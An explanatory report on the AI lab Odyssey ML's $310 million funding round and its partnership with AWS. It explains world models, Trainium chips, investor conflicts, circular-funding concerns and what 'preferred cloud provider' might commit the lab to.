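# Odyssey ML's choice of AWS and Amazon's Trainium chips

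## Odyssey, world models and the chips they need

On 17 June 2026 Odyssey ML, a small AI lab, announced a $310 million funding round and a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing. Odyssey's press release named AWS its "preferred cloud provider" and said the lab would use Amazon's own AI chips, called Trainium, "in addition to other chips". Amazon also invested in the round. Odyssey builds world models, which are AI models trained, mostly on video, to predict how a scene will change, including in response to what someone does in it. These models need specialised chips both for training and whenever someone uses them, so chips are a large part of such a lab's costs.

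### The company

Oliver Cameron, the chief executive, and Jeff Hawke, the chief technology officer, founded Odyssey in late 2023. Both had worked on self-driving cars, Cameron as an executive at Voyage and Cruise, and Hawke as a founding engineer at Wayve. They got the chance to spend time together at a London conference earlier that year, according to Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*, which was published by the fund that first invested in Odyssey. The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026) reports that their idea grew out of the basic problem of driverless cars, which is that a car has to predict what will happen next on the road before it can act sensibly. A world model attempts the same prediction for scenes of any kind.

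Odyssey was small for the sums involved, with 55 staff in Palo Alto, London and Zurich at the time of the deal, many of them from AI labs and self-driving start-ups (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). The Next Web put its earlier fundraising at roughly $27 million, so the June round raised more than eleven times that amount. Odyssey had only recently begun to offer its models to other businesses. It opened an interface for developers in January 2026, as Cameron announced in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (2026), and released a larger model in April only to selected partners in fields such as robotics, gaming and defence.

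### What a world model predicts

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes the text so far, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats. A world model works through a scene in much the same way, except that its unit is a frame of video and it has a second input. Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-1*, calls it "an action-conditioned dynamics model". It takes the current state of the scene, the history of earlier states and actions, and whatever action has just arrived, and from these it predicts the next state. If x stands for a frame and a for an action, the model estimates

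p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ),

the probability of each possible next frame given all the frames and actions up to now. The new frame then joins the history and the calculation starts again.

In an example from Odyssey's developer documentation, a user types a description of a softly lit portrait of a woman, filmed with a steady camera, and video of her begins to stream. While it plays, the user types a second instruction for the woman to paint her face green, and the model then predicts frames in which she does so. The paint was not planned when the stream began, and a different instruction would have led to different frames.

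A video generator such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo cannot do this. It generates all of a clip's frames together, so early frames depend on later ones as well as the other way round. A user who decides halfway through that the woman should paint her face has to write a new prompt and wait for a new clip. *Introducing Odyssey-2* (Cameron, 2025) reported that most such generators took one to two minutes to produce five seconds of footage, while Odyssey-2 produced a frame every 50 milliseconds. Researchers call a model "causal" if it predicts each frame only from earlier ones.

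One kind of model can be turned into the other. Odyssey-2 started as an ordinary video model that used both past and future frames, and Odyssey retrained it in several stages until it could work from past frames alone. The retraining makes the model interactive but also less stable. Each predicted frame becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors build up, and after a while the model is working from pictures unlike anything in its training data. Cameron compared using Odyssey-1, the lab's first public model, to "exploring a glitchy dream". To keep Odyssey-1 stable for five minutes or more, Odyssey gave it extra training on video from a small set of places, which made it less general.

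Odyssey's case for world models rests on this same difficulty. Cameron gives the example of an ocean wave. Earlier frames contain enough information to work out the water's slope, curvature and speed, and a model that captures these can predict that the crest will advance and the foam will drift. A model that has learned only what waves look like will go wrong after a few seconds. The need to stay coherent over a long run should therefore push a model towards learning some physics. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the physics is right. San Diego State University's *A talk on world models* distinguishes generating a plausible future from having a reliable world model. How much this matters depends on the customer. For a game, water that looks right can be enough, but a robotics company that wants to rehearse thousands of situations in simulation instead of on a factory floor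 needs the simulated robot to drop things when a real one would.

### The models up to June 2026

The press release names four pieces of research, all from the ten weeks before the deal:

- Odyssey-2 Max (April) was the lab's largest general world model to date, with about three times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, as January's Odyssey-2 Pro. Its score on the physics part of VBench 2, a test for generated video, was 58.52 against the smaller model's 49.67, as Cameron (2026), in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max*, reported.
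- Starchild-1 (May) generates sound together with the picture and responds to typed text, speech and actions as it runs. Cameron (2026), in *Introducing Starchild-1*, describes the main obstacle: sound and video change at very different rates, and an error in one can quickly upset the other.
- Agora-1 (May) lets up to four players fight one another inside a generated version of *GoldenEye*, a Nintendo game from 1997. One model keeps track of the shared state of the game and a second draws each player's view of it, as the technology news site The Decoder explained.
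- PROWL (May) is a training method and not a world model. Hawke (2026), in *Introducing PROWL*, describes a software agent that explores *Minecraft* and earns a reward for finding places where a world model's predictions break down. The world model then trains on those failures, and the agent has to look for harder ones.

Cameron (2026), in *Agora-1*, writes that Odyssey trained the first of Agora-1's two models directly on the game's internal state, which includes each player's health and position. The Irish Times, reporting on the demonstration that Cameron gave the press, said instead that the model had built its *GoldenEye* from "pixels, actions and sounds" alone. Internal game state is far more orderly than video, and nobody has equivalent data for a real street or kitchen. So although Agora-1 is good evidence that several people can share one generated world, it is weaker evidence that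 a model can learn a world's rules from video. Odyssey has since moved towards machines that act in the real world. Its next model, Odyssey-3, controls robots, cars and drones from one base, according to Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*.

### Training and inference

An AI model uses computing in two phases, training and inference. In training, a program runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. Odyssey uses it to generate each frame it streams to a player. A lab pays the large cost of training once per model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the time they spend.

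Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, using ten times as much computing as it had for Odyssey-2 Pro. The model first learned from a large body of general video how scenes tend to change, then learned to respond to actions, and finally was trained on long runs to keep its own small errors from piling up. Much of the expense comes from training on long sequences. The model can predict some events only if it has access to much earlier frames, and one minute of video at 20 frames a second contains 1,200 frames. Odyssey says it trains on sequences up to 20 times longer than those used in earlier work.

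In an article promoting Trainium, Amazon goes further and argues that world models need long, uninterrupted training runs, whereas large language models "can be trained in bursts". The contrast is doubtful. World models do need long runs, but developers of large language models also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks on end, and interruptions cost them money too.

They differ in inference. Odyssey-2 Pro runs at 22 frames a second, so it must produce a new frame about every 45 milliseconds. With Odyssey-1, a key press had to reach a data centre, be processed by the model and come back as a picture in as little as 40 milliseconds. A half-second pause hardly matters in a chatbot, but in a game it means about ten missing frames. The system also cannot generate frames in advance, the way a film service loads the next minute of a film, because the next frame depends on what the user is about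 to do.

Throughput is the total work a chip completes in a second, and latency is the delay before any one result is ready. Raising throughput often increases latency. A common way to raise throughput is to process requests from many users as a group, but then the first user has to wait for the last user's request to arrive. Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer in charge of Trainium, said in the press release that world models need "massive compute throughput with tight latency constraints". Diamant has a commercial interest in promoting the chip, but frame-rate arithmetic supports his description.

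The deadline also affects how Odyssey designs its models. They are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps until a picture remains. Each step takes time, so Odyssey trains its models to need only a few. It also estimates from the start of a design how fast the intended chip could run the model, to make sure the finished version will keep up. The model is therefore partly fitted to particular hardware before its training begins.

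One player may need only one chip. World Labs, a competitor, reported in *RTFM* (2025) that its real-time world model runs at interactive speed on a single Nvidia H100. The difficulty is serving many players at once. Cameron told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that Odyssey's tools cost between $2 and $4 per user per hour to run, excluding training. At that rate, serving a thousand people for three hours would cost $6,000 to $12,000.

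### Accelerators, clouds and Nvidia

AI models mostly multiply very large matrices, or tables of numbers. Each multiplication breaks down into a huge number of small calculations that don't depend on one another. An ordinary computer's central processor is built to do varied tasks in quick succession and is poorly suited to this work. An accelerator is a chip that does thousands of these small calculations at once. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia and others first developed to draw the images in video games. Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* defines GPUs as programmable parallel processors for training and inference.

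Trainium is Amazon's own line of accelerators. Despite the name, the chips are used for inference as well as training, and AWS lists world models among their intended uses. Customers rent them in large servers that link many chips into one system. Odyssey uses the third generation, Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026.

A cloud provider such as AWS buys the land, power, buildings, chips and network equipment, and customers pay for the computing they use. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that AWS typically pays for all this six to 24 months before it can start billing customers, and that the chips then stay useful for five or six years. A lab of 55 people would struggle to carry such costs, and its computing needs rise and fall with each training run. According to the same letter, Amazon at that time earned money from its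 chips only by renting them out through its cloud. A company such as Odyssey that wanted Trainium therefore had to become an AWS customer. By contrast, companies could rent Nvidia's GPUs from AWS or its competitors, or buy them outright.

Nvidia is the usual choice because its chips are widely available and well supported by software. Researchers have spent well over a decade writing AI tools for Nvidia's chips first, and often for no others, so a new model will normally run on them without much extra work. Jassy conceded that "virtually all AI thus far has been done on NVIDIA chips", though he added that a shift had begun. The research group Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon itself still relied heavily on Nvidia for GPUs when Jassy wrote his letter, as Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026) pointed out.

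Odyssey had also made the usual choice of Nvidia chips. It streamed Odyssey-1 from groups of H100s in 2025 and trained Odyssey-2 Max on B200s the following spring. In the week it announced the Amazon deal, its tools were running on H200s and B200s.

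## Who invested, and what a chip supplier's stake means

Odyssey had used Nvidia's chips and accepted its investment before turning to Amazon. Cameron (2026), in *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next*, reported on 12 February that Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, had invested in the lab. Amazon and AMD invested in June. Three of Odyssey's investors therefore compete to supply it with accelerators. A fourth, GV, is the venture arm of Google, which also designs AI chips. The amount each invested is not public.

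### The June round

The $310 million round valued Odyssey at $1.45 billion. Natural Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round, and its partner Jay Zaveri said in Odyssey's press release that this was the firm's largest investment to date. Odyssey also named Amazon, AMD Ventures, GV, the Swedish investment group EQT and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. It said there were other investors but did not name them.

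According to InvestGame's *Odyssey* (2026), the valuation is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. This puts a ceiling on Amazon's stake. If the whole $310 million bought newly issued shares, the investors in the round together received

310 ÷ 1,450 ≈ 21%

of the company, and each $10 million bought about 0.7%. Natural Capital and at least four others shared that 21% with Amazon. A lead investor usually puts in the largest sum, and if Natural Capital did so, Amazon paid less than half of the total and got under 11%. Amazon could in principle have bought older shares from someone else, but nothing suggests it did. It is almost certainly a minority shareholder.

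A second version of the announcement, Cameron's (2026) *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation*, puts the round at $325 million with the same valuation, and adds Nvidia and a firm called Axiom to the investors. The post is dated 8 June, nine days before the press release, so the higher figure doesn't seem to reflect growth in the round after the announcement. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on its investment, still gave the figure as $310 million on 26 August. Its description repeats Cameron's post almost word for word, including the list of AI labs whose researchers had invested, but omits Nvidia and Axiom.

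The $325 million post was therefore probably an early version that Odyssey revised before going public. However, the date on a web page doesn't always change when someone edits the text, and Odyssey could have added $15 million after August. Still, there is no known announcement of a larger round, and $310 million is the better-supported figure.

### When Nvidia invested

News reports disagree about whether Nvidia invested in the June round. The Irish Times, which republished the Financial Times' article, listed the investment arms of both Nvidia and AMD as investors. *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*, in The Decoder, did too, but it cites the Financial Times, so the two count as one report. The Next Web wrote on the same day that Nvidia was "nowhere in the Series B" and built its article around that absence. Kalita, reporting for Reuters, and Air Street Press also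 did not include Nvidia in their lists of investors.

The lists without Nvidia are weak evidence that it stayed out, because they closely match the one in the press release, which was openly incomplete. The Financial Times, which had interviewed Cameron, names Nvidia, and so does Odyssey's own $325 million post. But if that post was a draft, somebody at Odyssey later removed Nvidia's name, perhaps because Nvidia had dropped out or preferred not to appear beside Amazon. The evidence leans slightly towards Nvidia having taken part.

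The reports also conflict about whether NVentures' earlier investment, in February, was Odyssey's Series A, which is usually a start-up's first main funding round after the seed round. The Next Web described it as the Series A, but InvestGame records an $18 million Series A led by EQT in November 2024. Cameron's February statement lists EQT among the earlier backers and gives no series letter or amount for the new investment. The Series A was therefore almost certainly the 2024 round, and Nvidia invested about 15 months later.

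| Announced | Round | Amount | Named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Seed | $9 million | GV, DCVC, Air Street Capital |
| November 2024 | Series A | $18 million | EQT (lead), GV, Air Street Capital |
| February 2026 | No label | Not disclosed | NVentures, Samsung Next |
| June 2026 | Series B | $310 million | Natural Capital (lead), Amazon, AMD Ventures, GV, EQT, In-Q-Tel; reports conflict on Nvidia |

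The dates are when the rounds were announced, but the money could arrive earlier. For example, Air Street wrote its first cheque for the seed round in late 2023.

InvestGame's total for Odyssey is $337 million, the sum of the seed round, the Series A and the Series B, so it includes no separate amount for NVentures' February investment. InvestGame may have omitted an undisclosed amount. Or NVentures may have made a convertible investment, which turns into shares at the next priced round. Its February money would then have become Series B shares in June, and a reporter could reasonably have described Nvidia as either an investor in that round or an earlier backer. This would reconcile the reports, but no source confirms it.

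### Investor, supplier and owner

A strategic investor buys a stake for business reasons, such as winning a customer, as well as for the financial return. Natural Capital makes money on Odyssey only if its shares gain value, while Amazon can also make money when Odyssey rents servers from it, even if the shares become worthless.

Amazon is both a supplier to Odyssey and a shareholder in it. As a customer, Odyssey owes Amazon the price of the computing it buys and any minimum it has agreed to spend. As a shareholder, Amazon owns part of the company and may have voting rights. Only a controlling owner, with enough votes or strong enough contractual rights, could decide which chips Odyssey buys. Otherwise, Odyssey's managers choose the chips under the board's supervision, and an investor that wants guaranteed sales has to get a written promise, either as a condition of the investment or in a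 separate supply contract.

Investing in a company does not guarantee that it will favor the investor's chips. Nvidia invested in Odyssey in February, and by June Odyssey was publicly recommending Trainium. Nvidia has also denied that it favors the companies it invests in. After it announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI in September 2025, other customers worried about their chip supply, and a spokesperson promised to treat every customer as a priority "with or without any equity stake", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia promises its $100 billion OpenAI deal won't impact GPU supply*.

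### Why Nvidia and AMD would fund a Trainium customer

Timing partly explains why NVentures invested. Odyssey had not yet announced any deal with Amazon, and the chips it was known to use at the time were Nvidia's. A second investment in June would be harder to explain.

Even then, Nvidia would have had ordinary reasons to invest. Amazon also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so a lab that moves to its cloud can still bring Nvidia revenue. If world models become a large business, demand for all kinds of accelerators will grow, and Nvidia's shares in Odyssey will gain value whichever chip the lab prefers.

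Nvidia also invests widely. The Dutch research organisation SOMO counted 283 funding rounds that Nvidia joined between 2021 and 2025, in 241 companies, some of them actual or potential competitors. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) reported a conclusion by PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, that Nvidia backs several AI labs because it doesn't care which one wins so long as they all buy its GPUs. Nvidia itself says it aims for strong financial returns and more companies using its platforms. NVentures gives start-ups access to Nvidia's engineers and helps them build Nvidia technology into their products. That help arguably matters most at a lab trying out a competitor's chip.

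AMD's case is different because it invested in the same round as Amazon, whose deal with Odyssey became public the same day. AMD presumably knew about Trainium and still wanted the stake. It offers the start-ups it funds access to its Instinct accelerators, help tuning their software and joint publicity for the results. This support can encourage start-ups to try its chips, which AMD needs more than Nvidia does because most labs already use Nvidia's.

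Odyssey is not known to have committed to buying or renting AMD chips. AMD has been quick to publicise such arrangements with other labs. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* describes that lab, one of Odyssey's competitors, as expanding its computing on Instinct GPUs. In July 2026 AMD announced an investment in Anthropic together with a plan to deploy up to two gigawatts of its GPUs. AMD has announced no such arrangement with Odyssey, which suggests that there was no comparable purchase, though a small trial could easily have gone unmentioned. It is not unusual for competing chip makers to invest in the same lab. World Labs (2026) named both AMD and Nvidia among the investors in its $1 billion round in February.

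### The circular-funding objection

Amazon invested in Odyssey, and Odyssey will spend money at Amazon. Critics call such arrangements circular. The German broadcaster DW describes them as deals in which one company invests in or lends to another, which then buys the first company's products.

The following example uses invented numbers. A cloud company invests $100 million in a start-up.

1. The start-up spends $80 million of the money on the investor's cloud.
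2. The cloud company pays $50 million for the chips, electricity and staff needed to provide the service. It reports $80 million of revenue and $30 million of profit.
3. Stock market investors take the $80 million as a sign that demand for the company's chips is growing.
4. The start-up mentions its well-known backer and its large computing contract when it next raises money, and gets a higher valuation. The cloud company's stake is now worth more on paper.

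Nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything before the fourth step. The cloud company has invested $100 million, spent $50 million on costs and received $80 million back, so it is down $70 million and owns some shares. If the start-up fails, those shares become worthless and the cloud company also loses the customer that paid it $80 million. The objection is partly that these sales are misleading evidence of demand, and partly that the supplier could lose its investments and its sales together.

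These worries have grown with the size of the deals. Fortune (2025) described investors' unease after Nvidia announced its OpenAI investment. The following July, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre project and, separately, financing for OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

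Defenders reply that suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as Fortune acknowledged. Carmakers, for instance, lend people the money to buy cars. The start-up in the example also gets computing for its $80 million, which it can use to train a model. Whether the investment was sensible depends on whether outsiders later pay to use that model. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the largest technology companies were financially strong enough to limit the danger, and that he saw no risk to the whole industry. This answers the worry about risk better than the one about demand, because a supplier's wealth can help it survive a bad investment but doesn't show that anyone else wants the product.

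Odyssey's $310 million round is far too small to matter for the first worry. It is about one eight-hundredth of the guarantee Nvidia was considering for OpenAI. The second worry is also limited, because most of the investors do not sell computing. Amazon's investment can pay for Odyssey's spending at AWS only up to the amount Amazon put in. If Amazon had invested $60 million and Odyssey spent $150 million at AWS (both figures are again invented), at least $90 million would have come from other investors or Odyssey's customers.

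Amazon's investment makes Odyssey's choice of Trainium harder to interpret. If a lab with no ties to Amazon chose the chip, that would be fairly good evidence that the chip suited its work. Odyssey may have chosen it for the same reason, or because Amazon offered money and favourable terms. The Next Web, citing the trade publication Tech Funding News, concluded that outsiders could not tell which. Nvidia's stake makes favouritism towards Amazon a little less likely, since Odyssey had reason to stay on good terms with both companies. But it is hard to give this much weight without knowing how much each company invested.

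### Contract terms that would settle the question

The best public evidence about such contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and had access to internal documents that the companies had to hand over. These partnerships were much larger than Odyssey's round. The smallest, Google's, involved a $2.55 billion investment. The staff warned that their findings might not apply to other deals and took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

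Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the study but objected to the staff's discussion of possible effects on competition, which he regarded as speculation from a quick and narrow inquiry (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Their objection doesn't apply to the description of the contracts' contents, which is the part that helps in understanding Odyssey.

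A minimum spending commitment would matter most. In the partnerships that the FTC staff studied, the AI developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion at AWS over five years. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud provider had publicly maintained that they were separate matters handled by separate teams. In the documents, one provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it had little to lose, because it could resell the computing or use it internally if its partner failed to pay.

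Whether Odyssey made any such commitment is unknown. Several other terms would also affect how to read its deal with Amazon.

| Term | What FTC staff found in at least one partnership | What a similar term would mean for Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| Type of stake | Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic | Amazon would share in Odyssey's growth without voting on its decisions |
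| Advice and board rights | Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024 | Amazon could influence Odyssey despite a small stake |
| Equal treatment | A developer had to keep its models on the partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly | Odyssey could not keep its best model for its own service |
| Discounts | Some partners got much larger discounts than certain advertised ones | Odyssey's costs on Trainium would be a poor guide to what others would pay |
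| Information | A cloud provider could see confidential sales and performance data | Amazon could learn what world models need, and might use this in its own products |

The FTC staff also found joint work on chips, the only item that Odyssey and Amazon have announced in some form. According to InvestGame, Odyssey is working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, to make its models run well on Trainium. In the partnerships that the staff studied, developers tested the cloud providers' chips and suggested improvements, and one participant estimated that this had improved price performance, the useful work obtained per dollar of computing. At least one provider also valued its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. Amazon could have the same motive with Odyssey, which had trained its largest model entirely on Nvidia's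 chips.

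## What "preferred cloud provider" commits Odyssey to

Odyssey and Amazon have not published their contract. The public evidence is one paragraph in Odyssey's press release, a quotation from Ron Diamant in the same release, and a few sentences in Cameron's $325 million post, which was probably a draft. Together, these sources give six terms. AWS becomes Odyssey's preferred cloud provider, Odyssey will use Trainium, and it gets access to the latest Trainium chips. The two companies will also work together on optimizing Odyssey's models, on research and on selling. None of these terms includes an amount or a date.

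### Preferred, primary and exclusive

An exclusive provider is the only one a customer may use, at least for the kinds of work the contract covers. A primary provider does most of the customer's work. A preferred provider is the customer's stated first choice, which, unlike primary status, can't be confirmed or refuted from the customer's bills. These are ordinary business meanings, not legal definitions, so a contract can attach almost any duty to any of the three words. Odyssey might have to let AWS make the first offer whenever it buys more computing, or spend a fixed share of its budget on AWS. Or it might owe AWS only permission to use Odyssey's name in advertising.

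According to the press release, AWS "will become" the preferred provider, so it may not have been doing much of Odyssey's computing in June 2026. A lab can name a new preferred provider while older contracts keep most of its computing elsewhere. Cameron's post omits the phrase and describes the partnership only in terms of chips, research and selling. If the post was an early version, the companies may have settled on the label late, but Cameron could equally have thought it wouldn't interest blog readers.

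Preferred status can also be short-lived. In February 2023, Google Cloud announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had chosen it as its preferred cloud provider. Less than eight months later, when Amazon invested in Anthropic, Anthropic named AWS its primary provider but kept using Google's chips. As The Next Web noted on the day of Odyssey's announcement, "preferred" does not mean exclusive.

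### An exclusive deal: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The same announcement made Microsoft OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology, so the two companies evidently did not treat "exclusive" and "preferred" as interchangeable. In January 2023 they specified that exclusivity meant running all of OpenAI's research, products and API (the interface other companies' software uses to access its models) on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

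The companies then loosened the arrangement in steps. One step was a right of first refusal, which requires a customer to offer each new order to one supplier before going to another.

| Date | Microsoft's position | What OpenAI could do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exclusive cloud provider | Nothing without Microsoft's agreement |
| June 2024 | Still exclusive | Use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Azure |
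| January 2025 | Right of first refusal on new capacity | Buy from others when Microsoft declined an order |
| October 2025 | No right of first refusal, but the API stays on Azure | Buy computing from anyone |
| December 2026 | No longer the only cloud selling access to OpenAI's models | Offer at least one model through AWS |

The December 2026 entry is based on AWS's announcement that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. クラウド Watch reported the announcement in *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026).

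A customer can commit to spending an enormous sum with a cloud provider that has no exclusive rights. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI freer to use other clouds, and in the same agreement OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. Calling AWS Odyssey's "preferred" provider is therefore compatible with a spending commitment of any size, including zero.

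Odyssey's situation is only partly comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted more computing power than any one company was ready to build for it, so exclusivity had become a practical obstacle. AWS has many times the capacity that Odyssey, a lab of 55 people, would need. Odyssey is more likely to be keeping other suppliers for price and flexibility, and because its software already worked on Nvidia's chips.

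### Trainium "in addition to other chips"

Choosing a cloud and choosing a chip are separate decisions. In December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned to deploy two million more within two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Odyssey could move all its work to AWS and do nearly all of it on Nvidia GPUs without breaking any published term.

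The press release commits Odyssey to very little on chips: "In addition to other chips, Odyssey will also use AWS Trainium chips". It doesn't specify how many Trainium chips Odyssey will use, or whether it will train models on them, serve customers from them, or both. The business news site Verdict reported that Odyssey would use "a range of chips from AWS", but Odyssey did not specify that the other chips would come from AWS. They could just as well be GPUs that it rents from a different cloud. The release also says the two companies "share a conviction" that Trainium will deliver leading price performance, which is a forecast.

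Some coverage was less cautious. The Decoder wrote that Odyssey "runs on Amazon's Trainium chips", but in June 2026 Odyssey's products were still running on Nvidia's H200s and B200s, according to Cameron's account in The Irish Times.

송 (2026) reports in *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* that Odyssey presented Odyssey-3 at AWS's re:Invent conference in December as a model trained with Trainium3. This is the best evidence that the deal led to substantial use of the chip. Odyssey had opened a research preview of the model on 8 October, less than four months after announcing the partnership, so either the move to Trainium went quickly or Odyssey's engineers had started before June.

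It is still unclear whether Trainium3 did all of the training and which chips run the finished model. Cameron described a demonstration in which two robot arms, told to turn on a lamp, worked out that they had to plug it in first. 송 puts the inference cost of that task at about 20 cents but doesn't name the hardware. Odyssey has used Trainium to train at least one major model, but the chip's share of the company's total computing is unknown.

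### Access to the latest chips

Cameron's post says Odyssey would be one of "a small number of companies" with access to the "latest" Trainium chips, a claim that is not in the press release. Taken literally, this suggests that most companies could not rent them. But Amazon (2025) listed Trainium3 servers as available in December 2025, six months before the deal.

"Access" more probably refers to supply. In late 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers had taken all of the previous-generation Trainium2 chips and that Trainium3 could serve more customers, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents*. By June 2026, The Irish Times noted, Jassy had told investors that Amazon held about $225 billion in outstanding Trainium contracts. With that many orders waiting, a start-up could be entitled to rent the chip and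 still be unable to get enough of it. A place near the front of the queue would be valuable, and Cameron's sentence makes sense as a description of one, though Cameron did not mention a number of chips or a delivery date.

It is also unclear which chips "latest" will cover as Amazon releases new ones. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Trainium3SR, a version meant to speed up inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Faster inference would suit Odyssey, which has to finish each frame within milliseconds. If Odyssey's access extends to each new generation, that access is more valuable than an allotment of Trainium3, but neither company has linked Odyssey to the new chip.

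Cameron also wrote that Odyssey was the first world model company to receive "this level of support" from Amazon, which is hard to test. According to Amazon's promotional article, DeCart AI, a lab that makes real-time generative video, also trains on Trainium. The same article quotes Diamant praising Odyssey for tuning its model with minimal help from Amazon, so the support may have consisted mainly of chips and publicity, with little engineering time.

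### Optimizing, research and selling

The promise to optimize Odyssey's models for Trainium comes from Diamant's quotation, which lists it among several things Amazon is "excited" to do. The promise means that engineers from both companies will adapt the models to the chip. It leaves open how many engineers Amazon will assign, who pays them, and whether Amazon may give the resulting software to Odyssey's competitors, who could then skip much of the work Odyssey had done. Diamant also told the Financial Times that Odyssey's input would help Amazon develop Trainium further.

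The research term is even vaguer. Odyssey wrote that the companies would "collaborate on future research" but gave no subject, budget or plan to publish. The research could be about new kinds of world model, which would raise a serious question about who owns the results, or it could be the same tuning work described as research. No joint paper is known so far.

In business, "go-to-market" means getting a product to customers. According to the press release, the aim is to make "these use cases" more accessible, but that paragraph of the release hasn't mentioned any. Diamant's quotation provides examples, which are robotics, gaming and science. Kalita, writing for Reuters, described the term as an effort to bring Odyssey's models to market, particularly for applications that need a lot of computing.

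AWS has a standard system for selling jointly with its partners. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes a tool that partners use to plan joint marketing campaigns, apply for AWS funding for them, and measure the results. Odyssey is not known to use the tool, but joint promotion has begun. AWS gave Cameron a customer keynote at re:Invent, and Amazon published its article about Odyssey's results on Trainium.

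Evidence of actual joint sales is harder to find. Odyssey said at re:Invent that it had licensed Odyssey-3 to more than ten companies in robotics and related fields over the previous two months. Some of them may have come through AWS, but Odyssey had offered the research preview on its own website, and Popa reported in October that the humanoid robot company Flexion was already using the model. Nothing published requires Odyssey to sell only through AWS, or its customers to run the model there.

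Amazon has good reason to care where they run it. Cameron expects a robot's "brain" to sit in the cloud and send instructions over a network, and doubts that running models on the robot itself will become the norm. If Cameron is right, each robot would need rented computing for inference as long as it worked, and a factory with a thousand robots could be paying for it for years. Joint selling could then become worth more to AWS than Odyssey's own training runs, if the robots' owners also chose AWS.

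### Crusoe, the other cloud

Three weeks after the Amazon announcement, Crusoe, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, published a page celebrating Odyssey as its customer. The page, Crusoe (2026), is dated 8 July and quotes Cameron as saying, "Every founder in AI should work with Crusoe."

Odyssey used Crusoe for most stages of its work. It prepared video and images on Nvidia's L40S chips, adding machines for large jobs and releasing them afterwards. It trained its models on clusters of H100s and H200s, and it served an application called Explorer to hundreds of thousands of users. Its engineers also tested an early version of Crusoe's service for managing programs across many machines, and Crusoe built features they asked for. The relationship looks at least as close as the one Odyssey and Amazon announced in June.

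Crusoe's page is dated July 2026, but Crusoe most likely wrote or last revised the text between late January and late April. The page presents Odyssey-2 Pro, released on 23 January, as Odyssey's breakthrough. It doesn't mention the larger Odyssey-2 Max, released on 21 April, which a marketing writer in July would very likely have included. It also treats Nvidia's Blackwell chips as the next step, although Odyssey had already trained Odyssey-2 Max on Blackwell B200s. The July date may record only when Crusoe posted or moved the page. The page therefore probably doesn't show that Odyssey was relying heavily on a second cloud just after naming AWS its first choice.

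No firm evidence shows whether the arrangement with Crusoe continues, and neither company is known to have announced its end. Cameron's June statement about H200s and B200s is equally consistent with Crusoe, AWS or another GPU cloud. At least some training moved to AWS, because Odyssey-3 used Trainium3 and Crusoe does not rent out Amazon's chips. Data preparation and customer service could have stayed with Crusoe. The July date is weak evidence that Crusoe still regarded Odyssey as a customer, since companies sometimes leave up pages about former customers.

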